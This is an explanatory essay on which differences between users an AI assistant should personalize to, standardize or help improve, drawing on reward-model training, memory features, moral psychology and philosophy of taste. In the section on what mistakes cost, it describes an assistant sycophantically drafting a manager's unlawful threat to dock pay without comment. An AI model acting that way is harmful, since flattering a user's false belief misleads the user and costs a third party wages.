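# Which differences between users an AI assistant should adapt to, hold to a common standard, or help to improve

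## How users differ and what an assistant can do about it

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to continue a piece of writing. Hundreds of millions of people use these assistants for work messages, medical questions, homework and much else, and they differ in what they like, what they know and what they think is right. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection think tank, defines personalization in *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* as the features that adapt an AI system to one user's preferences, behaviour, history or context. Developers have added many such features since 2024. Deciding which differences between users these features should adapt to is harder, because a user's wishes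 are sometimes based on a mistake and sometimes affect other people.

### One request from five people

Suppose that five people each ask an assistant to help with a message to a colleague who missed a deadline.

Ana likes short, plain sentences. This is a taste, meaning that people can differ on it without anyone being mistaken and without much effect on others.

Ben is writing to a senior colleague in Seoul and wants to open with the colleague's first name. Korean offices commonly use the family name and a job title. That is a social norm, a rule people follow because they believe others in their group follow it and expect them to. It is also at least partly a convention, a norm that serves to coordinate people, so a different rule would have worked as well. Ben likes informality much as Ana likes brevity, but his colleague has expectations about how formal he will be.

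Chidi thinks candour matters more than harmony, and he wants to tell the colleague plainly that the delay let the team down. He is applying a value, which is a standard a person uses to judge what is worth doing. People also judge their own wants by their values, so Chidi may dread sending a blunt message and still think he should.

Dana writes confusing paragraphs and wants to write better. She differs from a clearer writer in skill, an ability that practice can improve.

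Eli manages the colleague and wants to warn them that he will dock a day's pay. He believes labour law allows this, but it does not where he works. Eli differs from other users here in a factual belief, a view about how things are that evidence can show to be right or wrong.

Psychologists have devised questions for telling some of these kinds apart, but real requests often mix them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) counts expertise, values and beliefs, and culture among the things that shape what people want from a model, and adds the task and the moment, which the list leaves out. Ana may want two lines on a busy morning and a full page when she has a serious decision to make, so knowing her taste isn't enough for an assistant to know what she wants today.

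### Why everyone gets much the same answer

A language model that has only learned to continue text is not much use as an assistant, so developers train it further on human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to build a reward model, a second model that scores any answer, and then adjusts the assistant until its answers score well.

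The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to request x. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The reward model's score depends only on the request and the answer, not on who is rating. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of two users, one who prefers a formal answer and one who prefers a casual one. Their choices cancel out, so the two answers get nearly equal scores and the reward model serves neither user. Indifferent raters would also produce nearly equal scores, so the scores cannot distinguish indifference from strong but opposing preferences.

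Uneven splits, by contrast, favour the majority. Gârbacea imagines that 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. The formula gives the direct answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Training pushes the assistant towards the higher score, so it leans towards direct answers with everybody, including the 40%. Developers usually penalize the assistant for straying far from its earlier behaviour, which weakens this tendency without reversing it. Gârbacea says that such training serves an "average user" who may not exist. That description fits a combination of features better than a single either-or feature, where training serves the majority. If 60% of people hold the majority preference on each of three unrelated features, only about 22% hold it on all three.

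Users' choices give some evidence that different models suit different people. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated users' preferences from about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models. In a simulation that gave each user whichever of ten models suited them best, 53% of users got a different model from the one that was best on average. The benefit was modest, with the matched model predicted to win 55% of comparisons against the model that was best on average.

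Gârbacea points out that a few thousand people, predominantly English-speaking, Western and educated, supply ratings for models that serve users in hundreds of languages. Pooling their ratings can therefore impose one group's manners on everyone else, even if no one intended it.

This training and the developer's standing instructions together set the assistant's default, which is how it behaves when nobody has said what they want. An assistant must have some default, because every message has a length and a tone. A company can change the default for everyone at once. In January 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT's default personality more conversational, and in May it cut back overly long and bullet-heavy answers, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Users who disliked the changes could pick another base style and adjust warmth and emoji use in the settings.

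### How answers come to differ

The simplest way to get a different answer is to ask for one. Ana can type "keep it short", or put those words into ChatGPT's custom instructions so that they also apply to later conversations. Some requests change a default without mentioning it. OpenAI (2025) publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. A February 2025 version separates defaults that a user must override explicitly from guidelines that context alone can override. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

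Memory carries information from one conversation to another. ChatGPT's version began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the system wrote mostly in response to strong cues such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts that a year later the company added a background process that goes through past chats and writes a description of the user, and that in 2026 it rebuilt memory around that process. The system then uses what seems relevant when answering. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may find it among the suggestions for lunch. Depending on the plan and region, memory can also draw on files and connected email, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can correct memory, delete items or switch it off, although the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it.

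Users write little of this record themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from ChatGPT users who donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember, store or forget something. The researchers identified these requests by trigger words, so they will have missed some that were phrased differently, but hardly enough to account for the other 96%. About half (52%) of all the memories held psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. The researchers judged 84% of the memories to be directly grounded in what the user had written.

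An assistant can also adapt to cues in the conversation, such as vocabulary, spelling or a mention of a city. Adaptation is most likely to go wrong here, because a cue may be better evidence about a group than about the person. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a system that infers from a user's region that the user is poor.

Researchers commonly call preferences *explicit* when the user states them and *implicit* when the system infers them, as *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, does. The distinction helps a developer judge how sure they can be that the user has a preference, but not whether to act on it. For example, Ben's wish to use a first name and Eli's wish to threaten a pay cut are both fully explicit.

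Developers also can't easily automate judging whether an answer suits its user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to do this reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order. Trained human raters agreed only moderately with each other. The paper concludes that the best judge would be the user, which is plausible for Ana but much less so for Eli.

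### Three responses and a hypothesis

An assistant can respond to a difference between users in three ways. It can personalize, changing its response to fit what it knows or infers about the user. It can standardize, applying the same rule to every user in a given setting, whatever each would prefer. (A default is weaker than a standard because the user can override it by asking for something else.) Or it can support growth, helping the user get better at something, as judged by criteria the user accepts or would accept on reflection. The assistant could respond in any of these ways to any of the five people.

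| | Personalize | Standardize | Support growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (taste) | Write short, plain sentences | Use the length and tone that everyone gets | Coach her to put up with longer messages |
| Ben (norm) | Open with the first name | Open with family name and title | Explain Korean forms of address so that he can manage the next message alone |
| Chidi (value) | Write the blunt version | Write the tactful version that everyone gets | Ask what he wants candour to achieve, and whether the draft achieves it |
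| Dana (skill) | Rewrite the paragraph in the voice she likes | Make the same edit to any confusing paragraph | Show her where a reader gets lost and let her redraft |
| Eli (belief) | Write the threat to dock pay | State the law as for any other user | Explain the rule and where he can check it |

The simple hypothesis is that the kind of difference determines the column, so the assistant should adapt to tastes, hold users to common norms, and help them improve their skills and beliefs. Values are the disputed case, since there are serious arguments for each of the three columns in Chidi's row. OpenAI's rules now cover more than one column. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec added defaults on following social norms and on supporting people's agency.

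Gârbacea offers a rival to this hypothesis that sorts requests by who feels the effects. She would let assistants personalize behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as style, format, register and the level of expertise they assume. Standards for factual accuracy, safety and harm to third parties would be the same for everyone, and value-laden topics would need safeguards such as transparency and user control. The two schemes agree about Ana. They nearly agree about Eli, because keeping the facts constant for all users is compatible with helping one user learn them. They differ about Dana, because fitting an explanation to a person's present level is different from raising that level. Gârbacea wants personalization to leave room for "epistemic and moral growth", but her three categories have no separate place for it. Ben's case is also awkward for her scheme, because a form of address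 looks like a matter of register, which she counts as safe to personalize, but it mainly affects the colleague in Seoul.

Dana's row also depends on her saying that she wants to write better. If she had only wanted to get the message out before lunch, a writing lesson would have been an imposition, however poor her paragraphs were.

### What the mistakes cost

Ignoring a user's taste does little harm each time. Ana sees at once that the draft is too long and says so. But the harm adds up if she has to say so every day, and if many other users have to do the same.

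When a message breaks a convention, the user who asked for it may never find out. Ben gets the greeting he wanted, but his colleague reads it as disrespect and replies a little more coolly. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and write a stiff, formal greeting when the colleague has signed every email to Ben with a first name. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) calls the first mistake over-personalizing, where a model treats the user's stated preference as sufficient and overlooks the local setting. It calls the second over-culturalizing, where a model enforces a general norm and ignores individual variation.

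Eli would probably be pleased with a well-written threat to dock pay. An assistant that supplies it without comment is being sycophantic, which means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the evidence or the user's interests support. The colleague may lose a day's wages and Eli may face a legal claim, but only after he has rated the answer. User ratings are therefore poor at catching this mistake, though they are good at catching the one with Ana. They still have some value, since Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy was the quality Arena voters valued most. But voters differed widely in how much weight they gave it, and a voter who shares Eli's belief would mark the correct answer down. Memory could make matters worse by carrying the false belief into later conversations as a settled fact about his situation.

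The assistant can impose a value on either Chidi or his colleague. If it softens Chidi's message whenever he asks for candour, it overrides his preference with its makers' preference for harmony, and does the same to every other user who thinks as he does. If it writes whatever he asks, his colleague lives with the consequences of a standard they may not share. Compromising is also a choice. Gârbacea observes that a model that averages people's values takes a middle position of its own, which may satisfy neither side. Eli can look up the law, and Ben can ask a Korean colleague how people in the office address one another, but Chidi has no such reference for how much a colleague's feelings should weigh against plain speaking.

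## How to tell a taste, a norm and a value apart

Ana, Ben and Chidi could all say "I'd rather the message sounded like this," so an assistant can learn little from the wording. Strength of feeling isn't much more useful, because people can feel strongly even about fonts. Psychologists get further by asking what would change a person's judgment. Someone who dislikes long emails does not usually think that everyone ought to dislike them. Someone who insists on driving on the left in London will willingly drive on the right in Paris. But few people who think it wrong to hit a child would change their minds if they heard that the local rules allow it.

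### Turiel's test

Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, built an experiment on this idea in the 1970s. He suspected that children separate morality from custom much earlier than Jean Piaget and his own teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, had thought. They held that small children have a single notion of wrongness, which covers roughly whatever adults punish. To show that children make the distinction early, Turiel needed a way to tell from a child's answers whether the child was thinking of a moral rule or a custom.

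The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* sets out the procedure. The researcher tells the child a very short story, or vignette, about a familiar kind of misbehaviour. One child pushes another off a swing, for example, or comes to school in pyjamas. The researcher then asks:

1. Was that wrong?
2. Would it still be wrong if the teacher said it was allowed?
3. Would it be wrong at another school, in another country or at another time?
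4. Why was it wrong?

Turiel classifies a judgment as moral if the child calls the act wrong and still calls it wrong on questions 2 and 3. He classifies it as conventional if the child calls the act wrong but accepts it once a teacher permits it or it happens somewhere else. He expected children to explain moral wrongs by harm, injustice or rights, and breaches of convention by custom, good order, authority or the risk of punishment. Turiel took the questions about authority and place from philosophers who had tried to define morality, although they never agreed on a definition.

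For about ten years, the results mostly matched his predictions. By age four, most children said that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, because it hurts. They said that wearing pyjamas to school was wrong only if the school had a rule against it. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies in this tradition and describes the same pattern in three-year-olds. Children also act on the distinction. In experiments reviewed in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not when it opted out of a convention. They held everyone to moral rules, but only their own group to conventional ones.

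*No Fair!* (Yucel, Brence and Vaish, 2026) reports a less clear-cut result. The researchers showed 62 American four-year-olds short videos of children doing things such as hitting, pulling hair, wearing pyjamas to school and sitting in the wrong place. The children rated the harmful acts as worse than the breaches of convention. The researchers then asked 30 of them whether each act they had called bad would be okay if the teacher said so. The children answered "not okay" 70% of the time for harmful acts and 64% of the time for breaches of convention, a gap that chance could easily produce. Yucel had found the same thing in an earlier experiment. Thirty children are too few to overturn a hundred studies, but the result suggests that how bad an act seems and whether permission would excuse it are separate matters that need to be measured separately.

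A stock example of a convention in this research is the rule against calling a teacher by her first name. Children who accept first names once the school agrees treat the form of address as a local rule. Ben could think of the office in Seoul in the same way.

### Matters people regard as their own business

A child can also answer the first question by saying that nothing was wrong. Larry Nucci, a close collaborator of Turiel's, studied the matters people regard as theirs alone to decide, which these psychologists call the personal domain. *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* gives choosing friends, picking entertainment and expressing personal preferences as examples. On this theory, such choices don't affect other people's interests, and no rule, written or unwritten, covers them. Young people enlarge the domain between late primary school and the end of high school,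 so a fifteen-year-old and her father may sincerely disagree about whether her bedtime is hers to decide.

Ana's preference for short sentences falls within the personal domain, but that domain includes more than taste. People also choose their own friends and careers, often by standards they would be ashamed to betray. An assistant can therefore know that a decision is the user's to make without knowing how much it matters.

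### Measuring moral conviction

Researchers in Turiel's tradition choose stories that they themselves consider moral or conventional and test whether other people respond to them that way. Linda Skitka, a social psychologist, lets people make the classification themselves. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to hold an attitude: as a preference, a convention or a moral imperative. People see a preference as a matter of taste and don't mind that others differ. A convention rests on what their group or its authorities say and applies only within the group. A moral imperative, they believe, binds everyone, whatever any authority says. The boundaries are gradual, and a person can hold an attitude with a little moral conviction or a lot.

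Skitka measures this by asking people directly. A typical survey question is how far their feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Other items concern fundamental questions of right and wrong, or moral principles. The survey leaves out importance and certainty because a person can be certain about the best route to work without thinking it a moral matter. It also leaves out whether people think their attitude applies to everyone. The theory predicts that people with moral convictions will think so, and including this in the measure would automatically confirm the prediction.

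That prediction holds up fairly well. Across three studies, Morgan and Skitka asked people about 21 disputed issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The stronger a person's moral conviction, the more they saw their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid for all times and cultures (0.44). These correlations are sizeable for survey research, but conviction accounts for only about 25% and 19% of the variation in those beliefs (the squares of the correlations). Many people hold a moral conviction and still accept that others may reasonably live differently.

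Moral conviction also makes people less likely to defer to authority. Before the US Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that states could decide whether to allow physician-assisted suicide, researchers had measured participants' opinions of the Court. Moral conviction about assisted suicide was a better predictor of whether participants accepted the ruling as fair than their earlier opinion of the Court was. In another experiment, Mullen and Nadler had people read about legal decisions, then gave them a questionnaire and a pen and asked them to return both. People who had read about a decision that offended their moral convictions were more likely to steal the pen.

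Peers also have less influence on people with strong convictions about an issue, who tend to stand by their view in public when the majority disagrees. They sit further away from someone they believe holds the opposite view and compromise less in bargaining games about political issues. Skitka and colleagues note that most of this evidence comes from politics and leave open whether convictions work the same way elsewhere. Most requests to an assistant are not political, so applying these findings to Chidi's message takes some guesswork.

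Moral convictions feel like facts to the people who hold them, so an assistant can't tell from a user's confidence whether the user is expressing a moral view or a factual belief like Eli's. The belief is factual if something could settle the question, as a statute settles Eli's.

Conviction also doesn't show that a view is correct. In the assisted-suicide study, people on both sides held strong convictions, and they can't all have been right. The philosopher William Frankena pointed out that "moral" has two opposites, non-moral and immoral. Turiel's questions and Skitka's survey can show that a person treats something as a moral matter rather than, say, one of etiquette, but not that the person has judged it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that researchers in Turiel's tradition, and some of their critics, occasionally forget this and write as though a judgment that passes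 his test must be true.

### Cultures that moralize more

Turiel also claimed that the acts people judge in the moral way are those that involve harm, injustice or a violation of rights. If so, an assistant could often guess from the topic alone whether a user's attitude is a taste, a norm or a value.

In the 1980s, the cultural psychologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues tested this by interviewing orthodox Hindus who lived around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and Christians and Jews in a middle-class neighbourhood of Chicago. In one story, a man has his hair cut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. In another, a widow eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either, while the Indians considered both serious wrongs. The Indians' answers fitted the moral pattern even though nobody in the stories seems to suffer.

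Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in 1987 that the two groups disagreed about the facts. The Hindus believed that a son who ate chicken so soon would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also believed that fish, a "hot" food, might arouse the widow and lead her to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and bring great suffering. Anyone who believed these things would see a victim in both stories. The reply is persuasive for these two examples, and it means that an apparent difference in values may rest on a difference in belief. An assistant can't check these beliefs against a statute, though, as it can with Eli's.

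The psychologist Jonathan Haidt then looked for acts in which people could find no victim. He and two colleagues told people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about a family who cook and eat their dog after a car kills it, and about other harmless but shocking acts, and asked whether anyone had been hurt. People in Recife, the poorer and less westernized of the Brazilian cities, moralized these acts more than people in Philadelphia. But in all three cities, people of lower social class moralized them more than people of higher class, and class made much more difference than city. A user's country is therefore a weaker clue than their class to whether they will moralize such acts, and an assistant that goes by country is relying on the weaker one.

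Social domain theorists, who follow Turiel, object to Haidt's questions. He asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, but people also punish breaches of convention. He also never asked whether an authority could make the act acceptable. Berniūnas and colleagues addressed both objections in studies from 2016 and 2020 by using questions close to Turiel's own. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless.

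Royzman, Landy and Goodwin raised another doubt in 2014. Suppose people are asked whether wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong in a country where everyone had agreed to allow it. They have to imagine that country and set their own habits aside. People who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking more often said that it would still be wrong. The researchers speculated that difficulty with this task might explain the class differences Haidt found, but they didn't compare the classes. The encyclopedia describes the whole cross-cultural question as unsettled. An assistant should ask about a concrete case, such as a colleague who signs with a first name, rather than an imaginary country.

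Landy (2016), in *Representations of moral violations*, argues that Turiel and Haidt are right about different things. People largely agree that a moral wrong is serious, wrong in other cultures too, and harmful in itself, but they disagree about which acts fit that description. In the first of three studies, Landy asked 251 Americans how wrong each of 25 misdeeds was, and whether it would still be wrong in a country where everyone had decided it was okay. Conservatives and less analytic thinkers are known to treat respect for authority, loyalty and purity as moral concerns more than other people do. Across the three studies, they also rated offences against these as more wrong, and were more likely to see them as wrong everywhere and harmful in themselves. If Landy is right, Turiel's questions are more dependable than his list of topics, although all three studies took place in one country.

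Even a form of address can be a moral matter to some people. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) cites a 1987 study by Nisan of children in traditional Arab villages in Israel. When asked about calling a teacher by his first name, the children gave most of the responses that are typical of moral violations. So an assistant can't assume that Ben's colleague would regard using a first name as just a slip of etiquette.

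### When an authority permits harm

Kelly and colleagues mainly tested the other half of Turiel's claim, that people judge harm to be wrong whatever the rules say. If that is true, permission should not change how people judge a harmful act. Earlier researchers had tested this almost entirely with schoolyard offences such as hair-pulling, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. Kelly and colleagues added stories about adults, and 1,635 people answered online. Each person read two versions of one story. In most of the stories, an authority prohibited the act in only one version.

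| Act | Said it was OK when not prohibited | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Distance in time also mattered. Many participants thought it acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. Of the participants, 11% thought slavery was acceptable in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% thought it was acceptable in the American South.

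In all six stories in the table, some people's verdict on a harmful act depended on the rules, and the number of such people varied with the act. Even with no prohibition, 56% rejected the spanking and 85% rejected the abuse of prisoners. A prohibition also gives people something else to condemn. For example, a sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is disobeying his superiors, and a participant who thought the training worthwhile might object only to the disobedience.

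Turiel and his colleagues gave a possible answer in 1991, long before this experiment. They wrote that the clear moral cases are those that involve harm or injustice "in the absence of strong conflicting concerns". The commando story doesn't meet that condition, because it mentions that most people in the military thought the abuse prepared trainees for capture. Other researchers have criticized the methods and analysis of Kelly and colleagues, and the debate continues. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar split among children. Most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but they differ over force that defends someone's honour or that an authority has ordered.

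Turiel's restriction protects his theory but makes it less useful, because the requests that are hard for an assistant tend to involve conflicting concerns, and he sets those cases aside. The experiment also shows how harmful it could be for an assistant to treat a user's sorting as final. If Eli's company handbook allowed managers to dock pay, Eli might consider the matter settled, even though his colleague would still be a day's wages short. Many participants reasoned the same way about the spanking once nobody had forbidden it.

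### How a taste becomes a conviction

A single issue can be a preference for one person, a convention for another and a conviction for a third. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt (2018), in *Attitude Moralization*, give abortion as an example. Some Americans prefer to have it available in case of an unwanted pregnancy. Some adopt their religious community's position without moral conviction of their own. Others see it as a matter of right and wrong. How people see an issue can also change over time. Providers in the United States once advertised abortion openly, and the first campaign to restrict it came from doctors who wanted less competition from midwives and homeopaths. Smoking has gone from a matter of preference to an increasingly moral one over the past 50 or 60 years.

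Psychologists call this change moralization, and they don't yet agree on what drives it. On Turiel's theory, people would moralize something because they come to see harm in it. Two experiments on abortion point to emotion instead. Participants watched pictures and words flash on a screen, then filled in a supposedly unrelated survey. Moral conviction about abortion rose only among those who saw pictures of aborted fetuses, and only when the pictures stayed up for a quarter of a second, long enough to register consciously. Pictures of abused animals or overflowing toilets had no such effect. Disgust, rather than a greater sense of harm, explained the increase.

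Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka found something similar outside the laboratory when they surveyed American voters in September 2012 and again in the week before the presidential election. Voters who felt enthusiastic about their own candidate, or hostile towards the opponent, came to see the choice in more moral terms. Overall, beliefs about the harm or good a candidate would do resulted from changes in moral conviction, rather than causing them.

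Eating meat seems to work differently. In three studies by Feinberg and colleagues, participants either took a psychology course that stressed animal welfare or watched videos about animal suffering in meat production. Those who came to see meat as a moral issue felt more disgust and guilt, but they also recognized more harm and connected it with principles they already held. Some participants reacted against the material and moralized meat less than before. Skitka and colleagues suggest that someone who sees meat as a matter of taste must first notice that there is a moral question, which takes information and thought. They suggest that a sudden strong feeling may be enough for abortion, because almost everyone already knows it is a moral question for somebody. This is still a hypothesis, and researchers know even less about how convictions fade.

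An assistant with a memory can misjudge users if it records what they prefer but not why. Suppose three users each say they don't eat meat. One dislikes the texture, one goes along with his family, and one thinks it is wrong to kill animals. The assistant might store the same note for all three, yet a soup made with chicken stock could suit the first, cause an awkward family dinner for the second, and distress the third. Moralization can also make a note out of date. The user who disliked the texture in March may have seen a documentary by June and come to think that eating meat is wrong.

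### Five questions for an assistant

We can summarize the research as five questions about any difference between users. The answers below are the most likely ones for Ana, Ben and Chidi, given what they have asked for.

| Question | Ana: short sentences | Ben: first name | Chidi: candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose business is it? | Mostly hers | His and his colleague's | His and his colleague's |
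| Would another way be fine if the people involved agreed to it? | Yes | Yes | No, he would still feel he was hiding something |
| Would another way be fine somewhere else? | Yes | Yes, offices differ | No, he thinks people deserve candour anywhere |
| Why does the user want it? | She likes it | It feels friendlier | People are owed the truth |
| Would the user stick to it on a day when they didn't feel like it? | No | Probably not | Yes |

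The last question, which does not come from Turiel or Skitka, identifies values that are not moral convictions. Someone may judge their own life by achievement or security, two of the basic values on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, without thinking that everyone else should. They could answer the questions about agreement and place much as Ana does and still hold a value, because they would keep to it when tired or tempted.

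An assistant should rarely ask all five questions aloud. The conversation usually contains most of the answers, and a question is worth the interruption only when the reply would change the draft. Ana's replies wouldn't change hers, so she would be right to find it absurd if her request for shorter sentences led to an interview. She and a friend who loves long letters have what philosophers call a faultless disagreement, even if she feels strongly about commas.

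Ben's column covers only his own attitudes. His colleague may see the form of address as a moral matter of respect, so the assistant needs to apply the questions to both people's attitudes. It can't interview the colleague, but it can ask Ben how the colleague signs emails. This helps because any offence here depends on local expectations, which the philosophers David Lewis and Cristina Bicchieri put at the centre of their accounts of conventions and norms. Landy makes the same point about eating a steak with one's hands in an expensive restaurant, which upsets the other diners only where people expect cutlery, whereas a punch in the face hurts whatever people expect.

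Chidi's column would look different if he had given another reason for being blunt. If he had said "our team agreed to be blunt with each other", candour would be a convention, and one that his colleague had presumably accepted too. If he had said "I can't stand padding", it would be a taste, though one that affects someone else. The assistant could find out by asking whether he would still send the message in this form if the team preferred a softer style. If he says yes, because people are owed the truth, the research on conviction suggests that he may see a softened draft as dishonest and not merely weak, and that hearing what most managers do is unlikely to move him. Skitka and colleagues report that people with moral convictions resist practical arguments more than moral ones, so he might listen to an argument about fairness to the colleague but not to one about efficiency. His conviction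 doesn't make the blunt message the right one to send. The colleague may be just as convinced that decent people don't shame each other over a deadline, and would then answer the five questions as Chidi does.

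## Tastes: when adapting to the individual pays

If an assistant writes briefly for Ana and at length for her friend who loves long letters, each gets what she wants and nobody ends up with a false belief. That makes taste the clearest case for personalizing. But people can train some of their tastes, and a system that has to guess them is often wrong.

### Disagreeing without a mistake

In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. In Kölbel's example, Olivia thinks Matisse was a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks Picasso was better. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them, and neither would be better off changing her mind.

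Some disputes about taste are different. Kölbel imagines Bob, who thinks the film star Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. A photograph could correct him. Similarly, Ana might dislike long messages only because she has never received a good one.

A short proof seems to rule out faultless disagreement. Suppose A believes a claim and B believes its opposite. If the claim is true, B believes something untrue, and if it isn't, A does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken.

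Realists accept the proof and say that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this leaves out a distinction people make all the time. Two people who disagree about how many others are in the room assume that somebody has miscounted and count again, but they don't look for an error when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty.

Other philosophers reply that Olivia and Felicity aren't really disagreeing, because each is only reporting what she prefers. *Relativism and Disagreement* (MacFarlane, 2006) points out a problem with this view, which is called contextualism. If "apples are delicious" just means that apples taste good to the speaker, then two people who argue about apples contradict each other no more than two people who introduce themselves with different names. Yet people do tell each other "Wrong!" about food, and MacFarlane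 even disagrees with himself at the age of ten, when he thought fish sticks were delicious. Relativists try to keep both intuitions by saying that the two people are arguing about the same claim, which can be true by one person's standard of taste and false by another's. Kölbel favours a view of this kind, while MacFarlane shows how hard it is to say what would then make the argument a real disagreement.

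An assistant doesn't need an answer. Contextualists and relativists would both interpret "make this better" by the standard of the person asking. A realist thinks there is a further fact about whether short sentences are better, but if careful readers can't detect it, an assistant can't use it to overrule Ana. The fish sticks example matters more in practice, because an assistant with a long memory may keep catering to a taste its user has outgrown.

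### Hume's trained judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume accepted that tastes differ but doubted that they are all equally good. His essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) sets out the opposing view that "a thousand different sentiments, excited by the same object, are all right", because a feeling only marks a fit between an object and a mind and so can't misdescribe the object (passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *David Hume on the Perception of Beauty*). Hume answered that nobody believes this about extreme cases. Ranking the minor poet John Ogilby alongside Milton would sound as foolish as saying a molehill was as high as a mountain.

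Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*, included in Lander University's *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*, to explain how one person's taste can be better than another's. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call the wine good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. Hume's ideal critics have this fine perception, along with practice, experience of comparing works, good sense and freedom from prejudice. Their joint verdict is his standard of taste.

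A teaching handout from the University of Warwick lists some common objections to Hume's standard of taste. One is that we may have no reason to care what ideal critics like. Another is that the standard looks circular, because we need good critics to identify good art and good art to identify good critics. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume also offers a way to identify good art without relying on the critics' verdict.

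In the wine story, the kinsmen correctly detected the key in the barrel, but a drinker who tasted the leather as clearly as they did might have enjoyed it. Training can improve what people notice without settling what they should like. Hume allowed for some innocent variation in taste and thought it natural to prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further and argues that the critics' joint verdict itself includes blameless differences.

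An assistant can tell a wine drinker that a bottle is corked, which is a matter of fact, and still recommend the sweet wines they enjoy. A drinker who asks to develop their palate wants help with a skill instead.

### Shared and private taste

Psychologists can measure how much people's tastes agree by asking a group to rate the same pictures twice, some time apart. If nearly everyone rates some pictures higher than others, that is shared taste. If one person rates a picture much higher than the rest of the group does both times, that is private taste. Changes in a person's ratings between the two occasions are noise.

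In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used this method on the attractiveness of faces. Across three experiments, private and shared taste each accounted for roughly half of the consistent differences in ratings. Averages over many people are stable even when individuals differ a great deal, and the close match between large groups' average ratings had led earlier researchers to think that people largely agree about faces. Edward Vessel and colleagues later found more agreement about pictures of faces and landscapes than about pictures of buildings and works of art.

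These studies tested only pictures, but if taste in prose works the same way, tastes in an assistant's answers should be largely private. A developer can serve shared taste with a better default for everybody, but has to personalize answers to serve private taste. Neither approach can do anything about noise, so an assistant that adjusts to every passing reaction will be responding to temporary moods.

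### How much there is to gain

The benefit of personalizing is the difference between two averages. One is the average rating if every user gets the answer they like best. The other is the average rating of the best single answer for everyone. If v(u, a) is user u's rating of answer a, and there are n users, then

gain = (1/n) Σᵤ maxₐ v(u, a) − maxₐ (1/n) Σᵤ v(u, a)

The gain can't be negative, because an assistant that knew everyone's tastes could still give them all the same answer. It is zero when one answer suits everybody best.

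The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula.

| | Rating of short answer | Rating of long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 users | 8 | 5 |
| 40 users | 4 | 9 |
| Average of all 100 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The best single rule, long answers for everyone, yields 6.6. Perfect matching yields 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4, a gain of 1.8 points.

Most of these users prefer short answers, but long answers have the higher average because the minority feels more strongly. A reward model trained only on choices learns the majority's preference, so it would favour short answers, which average 6.4. Choices don't show how strongly users feel, and ratings show it only if one person's 8 means the same as another's, which nobody can guarantee.

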